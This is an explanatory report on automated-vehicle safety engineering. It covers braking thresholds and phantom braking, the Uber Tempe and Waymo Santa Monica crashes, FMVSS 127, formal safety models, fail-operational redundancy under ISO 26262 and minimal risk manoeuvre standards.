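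At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer round her on the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before acting on an emergency. During this "action suppression", the system was meant to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was meant to take over. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. That worry is understandable, since 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its test cars were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the Uber, though such a collision doesn't by itself show that the car in front braked without cause.

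After that second, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the crash. If so, the car would brake to those limits. If not, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, and would not brake fully just to reduce the force of the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 63 km/h.

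The rule against braking to soften the blow is hard to defend on any estimate of the harms. By then the software was no longer checking whether the hazard was a false alarm, and a slower impact is nearly always less harmful than a faster one. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the woman when suppression began. By a rough calculation, braking at once within Uber's limits would have cut the impact speed only to around 50 km/h, because at 5 m/s³ the brakes take 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the car would have struck her at around 35 km/h, with about a third of the energy of the actual impact.

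The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever it was driving the car, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how the woman might have crossed the road. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them, usually by slowing the car enough to let her walk clear, and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have avoided her in fewer cases.

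The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. The car gave no signal when it began to suppress braking, so the operator had to notice the emergency unaided. Uber later removed the suppression, allowed full braking to make a crash less severe, and made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and the car stopped in time. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, under easier conditions than those in Tempe.

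### Braking for nothing

Drivers call needless braking by an automated system "phantom braking". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, has investigated it in several makes, and the harm varies widely. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year inquiry into about 695,000 Teslas. Typically, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with nothing in its lane, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking, and investigators identified no collisions. The complaints partly coincided with Tesla's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in 2021. After software updates in early 2022, complaints dwindled, to three in the first half of 2026. These events involved adaptive cruise control and Tesla's driver-assistance features, not the separate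 emergency-braking function.

False braking carries different risks in heavier vehicles and when the braking is harder. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers 347 reports of possible false braking by Daimler trucks, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler replied that the vast majority of such activations are very brief and reduce speed by about 5 mph. Trucks of the same models with another supplier's braking system had a much lower rate of claims, so much of the problem seems to come from the system's design. For Honda's CR-V and Accord, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related to false braking. A separate NHTSA file with the same title, on the Honda Insight and Passport, has 475 reports but only three crashes.

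These files can't show whether the braking systems do more harm than good, because many of the reports are unproven allegations and a driver whose truck stopped just short of a real queue has no reason to file a report. The files do show that false alarms can injure people, so F should not be set to zero.

A driverless car has no one to override hard braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that hard braking by Zoox's robotaxis had contributed to four collisions, when the company had only 258 vehicles. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and three caused injuries. According to the recall notice (NHTSA, 2025), the triggers for braking included a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk and a motorcyclist approaching fast from behind. Braking in response to the motorcyclist makes the feared collision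 more likely. Zoox presented data showing that a software update had resolved the problem.

### The American emergency-braking rule

One US standard, FMVSS 127, addresses both kinds of error. Its text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for vehicles ahead at speeds up to 145 km/h, and for pedestrians up to 73 km/h. In the track tests, the car must not touch the target. In one test, it approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 80 km/h with no help from the driver. Others use pedestrian dummies, including a child-sized one, and some take place in the dark.

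Two further tests are for false alarms. The car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate lying flat on the road, like those used to cover roadworks, and then at the same speed between two parked vehicles 4.5 m apart. In both tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g, about 2.5 m/s², to any braking by the driver. Both take place in daylight, on a dry track without overhead signs or bridges. They catch some classic radar errors, but a car that passes them could still brake for a shadow on a motorway.

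Carmakers object that the standard pushes the threshold too far towards braking. Their trade association, several manufacturers and the supplier Bosch argued that the high test speeds would cause more mistaken activations (Automotive News, *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say*, 2024). NHTSA made small changes and denied the other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Harris, Cheatum and Brown (*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026) report that the association challenged the rule in court in January 2025 and that the case has been on hold since the following month. They also cite NHTSA's estimate that the rule will save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries each year.

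The deadline in the standard is still 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031. The title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final, but the public has 60 days from publication to comment. Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to everyone on the road. Both sides have a point. Nearly all new cars already have some form of emergency braking, so the delay concerns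 the harder cases, but those include pedestrians at night, as in Tempe.

### Guarantees, and what they assume

A threshold determines what to do once a hazard has appeared. Roboticists have also tried to keep vehicles out of situations where every option is bad. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable Collision States*, define such a state as one from which every possible sequence of steering, braking and acceleration eventually leads to a collision. A planner that keeps the vehicle out of these states always has at least one sequence that avoids a collision. If the car in the worked example can only brake, it enters an inevitable collision state about 0.6 seconds after the object appears.

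To check exactly whether a collision is inevitable, the planner would need the future motion of everything around the car, with no time limit. Testing a few manoeuvres, such as full braking or a swerve to either side, takes less computation, and finding one that works is enough to show that the collision is avoidable. Predicting how other people will move is harder. If the planner allows for any movement they could make, almost every state on a public road is an inevitable collision state, because an oncoming driver could always swerve into the car.

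Passive safety is a more modest aim. The robot doesn't promise that there will be no collision, only that it will be at rest if one happens. Suppose that someone could run straight towards the car at speed u. The car needs v/b seconds to stop, so to be stationary before they meet it must keep a distance of

v²/(2b) + u × v/b

At 60 km/h, with a runner at 3 m/s, this comes to 20 + 7 = 27 m. The method assumes a top speed for other people but nothing about their intentions. *Provably safe navigation for mobile robots with limited field-of-views in dynamic environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) extends it to robots that cannot see everything, by assuming that something might come out from the edge of the visible area. The method suits a slow robot in a hall full of pedestrians, who can usually stop or walk round it. On a motorway, a car that stops in the middle lane still meets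 the method's definition of safety, even if another vehicle hits it from behind a moment later.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) relies more heavily on other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

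d = [ v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max) ]₊

- v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time, in seconds.
- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate during the response time.
- b_min is the deceleration that the rear car is sure to apply afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest that the front car might brake.
- The brackets with the plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero.

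The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The formula subtracts the last term, the front car's braking distance, because the front car keeps moving while it brakes. With both cars at 60 km/h, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 22 m. Doubling the response time to one second raises it to 35 m. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to respond within ρ and then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again.

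The guarantee holds only if the cars behave within these numbers. If the front car hits a stationary lorry, it stops far more abruptly than b_max allows, and the car behind may run into it despite having kept the prescribed distance. Larger safety margins help, but other drivers cut into the larger gaps, and each cut-in makes the gap unsafe again. RSS has further rules for lateral distance, right of way and places with poor visibility. Nobody collides if every road user follows all the rules, which assign responsibility for a collision to whoever breaks them.

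In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff (2020) describe a verifier that checks a car's plans while it drives. When an ordinary planner proposes a trajectory, the verifier computes every place that other road users could reach without breaking traffic rules. It then looks for a fail-safe trajectory that branches off from the proposal and brings the car to a safe state clear of all those places. The car follows the next stretch of the proposal only if the verifier finds such a branch. Otherwise it follows the fail-safe trajectory from the last successful check, so the default action is ready before anything goes wrong. In critical urban scenes recorded from real traffic, the car executed only safe trajectories, even when the planner was unaware of other road users.

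Pek and colleagues call this property legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others behave lawfully. When someone visibly breaks a rule, the verifier can drop that rule from its predictions for that person, but it may then be too late to avoid a crash. The woman in Tempe was crossing where Arizona law required her to give way, so a car could have hit her without violating a proof that covers only lawful behaviour. Arizona law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian on any roadway, so even legally, drivers must do more than avoid being at fault for the conflict.

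All of these methods also take the list of objects as given, with some allowance for measurement error. In Tempe, the planner relied on data that classified the woman at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object that wasn't moving. A proof based on that data would have been worthless. Formal methods are still useful because they require the designer to write down what the car assumes about other people, and a regulator can then challenge the numbers.

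### Steering and keeping a way out

At higher speeds, a car can steer round an obstacle later than it can stop for it. Moving sideways by a distance y with lateral acceleration s takes √(2y/s) seconds. If y is 2 m and s is 5 m/s², that is 0.9 seconds at any speed. At 60 km/h, the car covers 15 m in that time and needs 20 m to stop. At 130 km/h, it covers 32 m and needs 93 m to stop. Below about 45 km/h, braking needs less room than steering. The calculation leaves out the time to turn the wheel and straighten up again, so the real advantage of steering is somewhat smaller.

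The gap between the last moment to brake and the last moment to steer explains part of the dispute over FMVSS 127. At 80 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² has to start about 1.6 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle, while a driver could still steer round it with about 0.9 seconds left. Between those two points, a driver who is about to change lanes can look much the same to the software as one who has not noticed the vehicle, so a system that must avoid every contact will sometimes brake for a driver who would have steered clear.

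Steering has its own risks because it needs a clear lane or shoulder beside the car. If the car brakes on a false alarm, it surprises the driver behind, but if it swerves, it could move into the path of a cyclist who was in no danger before. Braking and steering also share the tyres' limited grip. If the tyres can provide 9 m/s² in total, braking at 7 m/s² leaves √(9² − 7²), or 5.7 m/s², for steering. FMVSS 127 defines emergency braking as using only the brakes, so the car stays in its lane and the consequences of an error are fairly predictable.

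Contingency planning tries to postpone the choice safely. The car plans one trajectory in case the hazard is real and another in case it isn't, and makes the two identical at first so that it doesn't have to commit until they diverge. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes, 2019) describes a test of this on a research car approaching a bend that might be icy. The car took a more cautious line into the bend, which greatly reduced the consequences when there was ice. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to blind spots. Its planner computes where a hidden vehicle could emerge, derives speed limits from that, and plans a trajectory for making progress together with a fallback.

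In the example with the object 30 m ahead, a car that holds its speed while it looks again has 0.6 seconds before it must brake fully. If it brakes gently at 3 m/s² in the meantime, it has 1.2 seconds. A false alarm then slows the car by about 13 km/h, which a following driver can cope with much more easily than an emergency stop. Uber's software did not have the option of gentle braking when an emergency began, and treated the choice as one between doing nothing for a second and braking hard.

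### Santa Monica, January 2026

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo with no passengers struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from 3 March, describes five cars queuing in the opposite lane. The child got out of the last car and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked, hit the child near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. The child fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road.

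The car was in a 25 mph school zone, about 12 m beyond the end of a 15 mph one. Unlike the Uber, it braked, and from 27 km/h it needs only about 4 m to stop at 7 m/s². Its earlier choice of speed alongside a row of vehicles that could hide a child may have mattered more. Passive safety can be used to estimate a more cautious speed. If a child running at 3 m/s first becomes visible 2 m from the car's path (assumed figures, not findings from the investigation), the child reaches the path in 0.67 seconds. To be at rest by then, a car that brakes instantly at 7 m/s² must be going no faster than 4.7 m/s, or about 17 km/h. If the software takes 0.2 seconds to react, the limit falls to about 12 km/h.

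Driving at 12 km/h past every row of parked cars would make a city service very slow and would probably provoke risky overtaking. Outside a school at drop-off time, though, children are far more likely to run out, and slowing down adds only a few seconds. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car drove with appropriate caution given the time of day, the school and the children nearby. The agency is also examining what the car did after the impact, an issue that the Cruise robotaxi crash of 2023 made prominent. NTSB had not determined the probable cause as of its March account.

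## Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A car needs working brakes, steering, sensors, power and a computer to brake for a child or steer round a stopped lorry. A fault in any of these can prevent the software from choosing the default action. In heavy lorries, for example, compressed air holds the parking brakes off against strong springs. If the air leaks away, the springs apply the brakes and the lorry stops wherever it is. This prevents a runaway on a steep hill, but on a level crossing it leaves the lorry in the path of a train.

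The default action a designer wants to keep available determines how much of the system must survive a fault. To stop within its lane, a car needs brakes, a little steering and a computer that has stored the shape of the lane ahead. To reach a hard shoulder 300 metres away, it needs all of that for perhaps 20 seconds, plus sensors that cover the traffic beside and behind it. If the surviving parts can only brake, the car will stop in its lane even when its software has correctly identified the shoulder as safer.

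### Terms for what happens after a fault

Engineers use several terms for this, not always consistently. These are the usual meanings, each with an example from a vehicle:

- **Fail-silent:** a faulty component sends nothing instead of sending something wrong. A brake computer that detects an error in its own calculations stops issuing commands, and a second computer can then take over without competing with it.
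- **Fail-safe:** a fault leads to a safe state, usually because the function shuts down. A truck's spring brakes are fail-safe wherever standing still is safe.
- **Fail-passive:** a fault may end the function but does not disturb the vehicle's motion. If power steering fails passively, the wheel becomes heavy but does not pull to one side.
- **Fail-operational:** the function continues after a fault, for at least a stated time. A steering system with two motors on separate power supplies can still steer when one motor fails.
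- **Degraded operation:** the vehicle carries on with reduced performance. A car that has lost its long-range radar might slow down until its other sensors can see far enough ahead for it to stop.

Designers often build a fail-operational system out of two fail-silent computers, so more than one of these terms can apply to the same vehicle. Degraded operation is also spreading to factory machines, where the standard response to a fault has long been to cut the power. ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, describes degraded operation as a time-limited complement to cutting the power, allowed only after certain defined faults.

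### How much time a fault leaves

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in those systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the most stringent. The standard also sets time limits, the most important of which is the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) defines this interval as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event.

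Suppose a steering fault pushes a car sideways at 2 m/s², and its wheels are 0.8 m from the lane marking. They reach the marking after √(2 × 0.8 / 2), or about 0.9 seconds. If crossing the marking counts as the hazardous event, the car has 0.9 seconds to detect the fault and react to it. If detection takes 0.1 seconds and switching to a second steering motor takes 0.2, the car drifts 9 cm before the switch is complete and another 9 cm while the second motor steers back equally hard, so it stays well inside its lane.

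An engineer might instead decide that the hazard begins when the car could touch a vehicle 1.8 m away, which gives 1.3 seconds for the same fault. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* points out that engineers can definitively record when a fault occurs, but currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. If an engineer sets the start of the hazard too late, a slow backup will look adequate.

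Once the second motor has taken over, the car can still steer but has no backup motor. In ISO 26262, emergency operation is the period from then until the car reaches a safe state. The emergency operation time interval is the length of this period, and the emergency operation tolerance time interval is the longest it can last without unreasonable risk. If the car needs 20 seconds to reach a hard shoulder, the remaining motor, its power supply and its cooling must all keep working for at least that long.

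The logic that switches between channels needs particular care because an error could put a faulty computer in control of a working car. In *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), the fallback has to meet only level B, since the car is slowing down and the risk is lower. The switching logic has to meet level D and complete the switch within the fault-tolerant time interval.

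The ISO guidelines that accompany ISO 26262 include a chapter on functions that must stay available to be safe. In *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs*, however, Schorn (2021) considers that the standard does not sufficiently cover the safety analysis needed to move from fail-safe to fail-operational vehicles. In July 2024, ISO marked the vocabulary part of the 2018 edition for revision.

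### How automatic landing deals with a fault

Aircraft designers faced this problem long before carmakers did. An autopilot can land an aircraft in thick fog, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was already issuing guidance on such landings in the 1970s. If something fails during the approach, the crew can either continue or go around (abandon the landing and climb away).

The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018) distinguishes two types of landing system. In one type, called fail-passive, a fault does not make the aircraft deviate significantly from its path, but the system may no longer be able to land it. The crew must then go around, wherever on the approach the fault occurs, unless the pilot judges that continuing is safer. Fail-passive landings have a decision height, typically no lower than 50 feet, by which the pilot must see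 enough to verify that the aircraft will touch down in the right place.

A fail-operational landing system can complete the landing after any single component fails. Designers can build one from two self-monitoring fail-passive autopilots, or from three autopilots, so that two can still check each other after one fails. The extra equipment lets crews land in denser fog. The lowest permitted visibility at touchdown is about 175 m for a fail-passive system and about 75 m for a system that is fail-operational during both landing and rollout along the runway.

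A fail-operational system has an alert height, which the airline sets at or below 200 feet and normally no lower than 50. If a redundant part fails above that height, the crew must go around, even though the remaining parts could probably land the aircraft. If it fails below that height, the crew may continue. On a standard 3-degree approach at 140 knots, an aircraft descends about 12 feet per second, so from 200 feet it touches down in roughly 16 seconds. A second fault in that time is very unlikely. Higher up, there is more time for something else to fail and more room to climb away.

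A safe go-around must remain possible below the alert height, down to touchdown, except after failures that the regulator classes as extremely improbable. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* defines "extremely improbable" as a probability of one in a billion or less, per flight hour or per event such as a landing.

A car could apply a similar rule to tunnels. If one of its two steering motors fails before the entrance, the car should stay out, but if the motor fails inside, the car should usually drive on to the exit, which takes up to 90 seconds in a 2 km tunnel at 80 km/h. The car should use the tunnel only if its tolerable emergency operation time is longer than that.

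### Two brake channels and a shared cause

A rough calculation shows how much the time after a first fault matters. In this illustrative example, a car has two independent brake channels, either of which can stop it, and each fails on average once in 100,000 hours. The failure rate λ is therefore 0.00001 per hour. Either channel can fail first, so first faults occur at a rate of 2λ. The other channel then fails within the next T hours with a probability of about λ × T, which gives

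rate of losing both = 2 × λ² × T

If the car stops within 10 seconds of the first fault, T is 10/3,600 of an hour and the car loses both channels about once in 1.8 trillion hours. If it drives on for an hour, it loses both about once in 5 billion hours, which is 360 times as often.

Suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels at once, such as water in a shared connector or the same error in both programs. These joint failures occur at a rate of 0.01 × λ, or once in 10 million hours, however quickly the car stops.

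| After the first fault | Both lost independently | Both lost through a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stops within 10 seconds | once in 1.8 trillion hours | once in 10 million hours |
| Drives on for an hour | once in 5 billion hours | once in 10 million hours |

Even if the car drives on for an hour, shared causes are 500 times as frequent as independent double failures, so the extra driving raises the total risk of losing the brakes by only 0.2%. For automated driving, Schorn cites a required mean time to failure of a billion hours. To reach that with these brake channels, the designer would have to limit shared failures to about one in 10,000. Separating the cables, power supplies and software would help much more than buying more reliable parts.

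The calculation assumes that a shared cause makes both channels fail at the same instant. ISO calls this a common cause failure, and distinguishes it from a cascading failure, in which one component's failure causes another's. For example, a short circuit might overheat one brake controller and then, a few minutes later, the one next to it. Stopping within 10 seconds helps a great deal against that kind of failure, so the small difference in the example does not justify letting a car keep driving.

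Checks meant to catch shared failures can also miss them. In an example from ISO, a system compares two temperature sensors and moves to a safe state if their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift in the same direction, the difference stays small and the system keeps operating on two wrong readings.

The calculation also assumes the car detects the first fault. If either channel can fail without warning, and a workshop tests them only every 500 hours, the car loses both about once in 20 million hours (λ² × 500), even without a shared cause. Testing both channels before every one-hour trip reduces this to once in 10 billion hours.

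### Building the second channel

Many aircraft use triple modular redundancy, in which a voter compares the outputs of three computers and passes on the majority result, so one faulty computer cannot affect the outcome. According to Schorn, the Boeing 777's flight computers use this pattern, with deliberate differences between the redundant parts. Carmakers usually want a cheaper design. A car can also normally reach a safe state sooner and more easily than an aircraft, so it has to tolerate only a single fault until it gets there.

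The common solution in cars has two channels. One computer drives while the other waits, and both are fail-silent. If the waiting computer is already running, it can take over quickly but uses energy and wears out. If it is switched off, it lasts longer but needs time to start, which counts towards the fault-tolerant time interval. The computers usually detect a failure through a heartbeat, a message each one sends at regular intervals. When the driving computer's messages stop, the waiting one takes over.

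Schorn also describes a cheaper arrangement with a powerful main computer and a simpler backup for "limp-home" driving. In one version, two fast processors calculate what the car should do, and a separate safety processor checks their results before passing them to the brakes and steering. The backup sends commands continuously, but the brakes and steering use them only when the main computer's commands stop arriving. This works only if the main computer stops sending commands when it fails. If it keeps sending plausible but wrong ones, the brakes and steering will follow those instead of the backup's.

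A second computer is of little use if both depend on the same battery, so the duplication has to extend to power, communication links, sensors, and the motors and valves that move the steering and apply the brakes. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in the United States, requires its trucks to stay safe without outside help. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a letter to a US senator, that a truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request for remote assistance went unanswered. To do this after a fault, the truck needs working brakes, steering, power and sensing, and a computer able to complete the manoeuvre.

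Designers can reduce shared failures by making the channels different. One automotive case study in Schorn's review used an Infineon safety processor in one channel and two ARM microcontrollers in the other. But *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) warns that diversity does not guarantee better safety or availability. Two teams that write different programs from the same specification will both reproduce any mistake in it, and two designs are harder to test and maintain than one.

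### A simple controller that can take over

The software that drives a car through a city is too complex to verify completely. Run-time assurance is a way to use it anyway. A monitor checks the software while it runs, and switches control to a much simpler controller before the situation becomes one that the simpler controller could not handle. The best-known form is the Simplex pattern, which engineers originally developed to upgrade control software without stopping the machine. If the new software malfunctioned, the reliable old version took over.

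The difficult part is choosing when to switch. Suppose that the simple controller can only brake, at 5 m/s², and needs 0.3 seconds to take over. At 90 km/h, or 25 m/s, the car travels 7.5 m in that time and another 62.5 m while braking. The monitor must therefore switch before the gap to a stationary vehicle falls below 70 m. Switching later leaves the simple controller unable to prevent a crash, while switching much earlier will often interrupt complex software that was about to change lanes safely. The verifier of Pek and colleagues works on the same principle but computes a new fail-safe trajectory for each situation instead of using one fixed response.

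For safety-critical uses, the simple controller and the switch need their own hardware, because a crash of the complex software could otherwise disable them too. Some researchers go further and restart the whole computer when the monitor detects a fault, but this works only if the vehicle can do without the computer during the restart, which a car halfway round a bend probably can't.

A more basic limitation is that the method can only be as safe as its fallback. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s is 8 m from the danger zone around a railway track when its main computer fails. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 10 m to stop, so it comes to rest with its front 2 m into the danger zone. The monitor may have worked perfectly, and an engineer may have proved that the simple controller always stops the car within 10 m, but the proof rests on the assumption that a stationary car is safe. If the danger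 zone is 6 m wide and the car is 5 m long, the car needs to travel 19 m to clear it, which takes 1.9 seconds at constant speed. A fallback that can hold the car's speed and steer for two seconds would be enough. The monitor would also need information on where the track is, and whether a train is coming or the road beyond is blocked, so the simple controller would become more complex.

*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* observes that a car can usually reach a minimal risk condition in far less time than the trip takes. A separate safety system can therefore keep the car safe by abandoning the trip, and it can be simpler than the main system because it never has to reach the destination. This is a good argument for Simplex on roads with frequent places to stop. On a long bridge without a shoulder, the safety system has to do nearly everything the main system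 does, so it can't be much simpler.

### When a backup is worth its cost

Whether to pay for a fail-operational system depends heavily on where the vehicle drives. Suppose, for illustration, that a car's main computer fails once in 10,000 hours, and that without a backup the car stops in its lane. On a motorway, one such stop in 1,000 might lead to a serious crash, or one crash per 10 million hours. If each car drives 3,000 hours a year, there would be one crash a year for every 3,333 cars. A backup that always works and costs $400 per car per year would therefore cost about $1.3 million per serious crash prevented. On quiet streets, where perhaps one stop in 20,000 leads to a serious crash, the same backup would cost about $27 million per crash prevented. For a slow shuttle on a campus, fail-safe brakes and a good warning light may be the better purchase.

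Extra hardware also brings extra faults. In the brake example, a car with one channel has a brake fault every 100,000 hours, while a car with two channels has one every 50,000 hours. The second car almost never loses its brakes altogether, but brake faults force it to end a trip twice as often, and each of those stops carries some risk. A monitor also adds false alarms. Aircraft can often use spare equipment to postpone a repair, but a driverless car that keeps driving on its last brake channel has no backup if that channel fails.

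For fast driverless vehicles, the case for some duplication is still strong, because nobody on board can take over the brakes or steering. But Schorn notes that the backup often need not be a full copy of the main system, since it runs only for the short time needed to reach a safe state. Money for a third computer would probably be better spent on making the first two fail independently.

### When nothing in the car has failed

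Everything so far concerns a machine with a fault, but the Uber car that hit a pedestrian in Tempe had working sensors and a working computer. Its software repeatedly misclassified her. A second computer running the same software on the same sensor data would have made the same mistakes at the same moments, and the heartbeat signal would have shown no fault.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that functional safety, the subject of ISO 26262, concerns malfunctions and not the safety of a system's intended behaviour. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It addresses hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, for example because a camera cannot see through low sun or the software has no category for a person pushing a bicycle.

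The gap extends beyond perception. Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues (2018), in *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles*, analysed an unmanned vehicle that slowly follows a road-maintenance crew along the hard shoulder to protect the workers from traffic. They found cases in which, even without any fault, the workers' responsibilities were unclear and somebody could activate unmanned driving where it was forbidden. They write that analysing only malfunctions would have resulted in "hazards in high quality software running on fail-safe or fail-operational hardware". They changed the definition of the driving function instead of adding equipment.

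Redundancy can help with a difficult scene if the second system senses it differently. In Tempe, the Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the collision with the pedestrian if Uber had left it on. Radar can likewise detect a vehicle that low sun hides from a camera. But two systems that sense differently will sometimes disagree. With three computers, a voter can take the majority result, but if a radar detects an obstacle and a camera shows an empty road, there is no majority, and the car has to choose which to act on by weighing a false alarm against a miss.

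Sometimes no sensor on the car can supply the missing information. In another of Bagschik and colleagues' examples, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph (40 km/h) while a parked van hides two people who are waiting to cross. Every component works, and duplicating them would not make the people visible. The researchers derive the safety goal of approaching the crossing at an adequate speed. They deliberately leave "adequate" open because the right speed depends on the weather, the distances and what the people might do, and the car has to work it out as it drives.

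## Choosing where a vehicle stops: minimal risk standards

After a fault, a car that can still brake, steer and sense part of its surroundings often has a choice of where to stop. It could halt in its lane within seconds, or drive on to a hard shoulder, a motorway exit or a car park. The stable, stopped state it reaches is called the minimal risk condition (MRC), and the driving that takes it there is the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). Standards bodies have defined both terms and regulators have written them into law, but mostly without specifying how safe the stopping place must be.

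### What the definition requires

Most definitions of an MRC go back to SAE International's J3016. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives the wording then in use, which described an MRC as a condition that the user or the driving system can put the vehicle in after the fallback, to make a crash less likely when a trip "cannot or should not be completed". The 2021 wording, which ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) adopts, differs in two places. It calls the condition "stable, stopped", so a car still moving slowly at 20 km/h has not reached an MRC. It also replaces "completed" with "continued", which seems to cover a car that pulls over, recovers and finishes its trip later.

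BSI made a similar change to its own vocabulary between January and June 2020. It first defined a minimal risk condition (MRC) as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", and later as one that a vehicle enters to "reduce the risk of a crash". The later definition only requires the risk to be lower than before, rather than the lowest available.

J3016's definition doesn't specify what the risk should be lower than. The obvious comparison is with driving on, which is often a low standard. If a car's sensors are failing, standing still in the middle lane may well be safer than continuing at 130 km/h, so the middle lane would meet that standard even with an empty hard shoulder one lane away.

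Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, distinguishes two meanings of "minimal risk condition" (MRC) in a piece for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022). The attainable MRC is the state a vehicle can reach given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected MRC is the state it should reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. Smith argues that J3016 defines the attainable kind, but that people often mean the expected kind, and that J3016 sometimes uses the term that way too.

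For example, a car with working brakes and steering might stop in its lane because its software cannot change lanes when one camera is not working. Stopping in the lane is then its attainable minimal risk condition (MRC), while stopping on the hard shoulder is its expected MRC. If a regulator requires only the attainable MRC, a company with a weaker driving system has an easier standard to meet.

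### Straight stops, lane stops and shoulder stops

ISO 23793-1, published in July 2024, is the international standard for the manoeuvre itself. It applies to light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5, and ISO gives three kinds of event that can set off an MRM:

- a failure of the driving system, one of its components or another part of the vehicle
- a risk that a Level 3 or 4 vehicle will leave its operational design domain (ODD)
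- at Level 3, a person who does not respond to a takeover request

The aim of a minimal risk manoeuvre is to stop the car in the safest achievable way, which is not necessarily the quickest. The car may break traffic rules to reduce the risk, for instance by stopping in a lane where stopping is illegal. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the driving system cannot return to normal operation by itself.

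A temporary stop does not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) as long as the system can still drive and the car is within its operational design domain. The Waymos that waited for confirmation at dark signals in San Francisco were arguably making temporary stops. If so, MRM rules would not have applied to them, however long they stayed in the lane.

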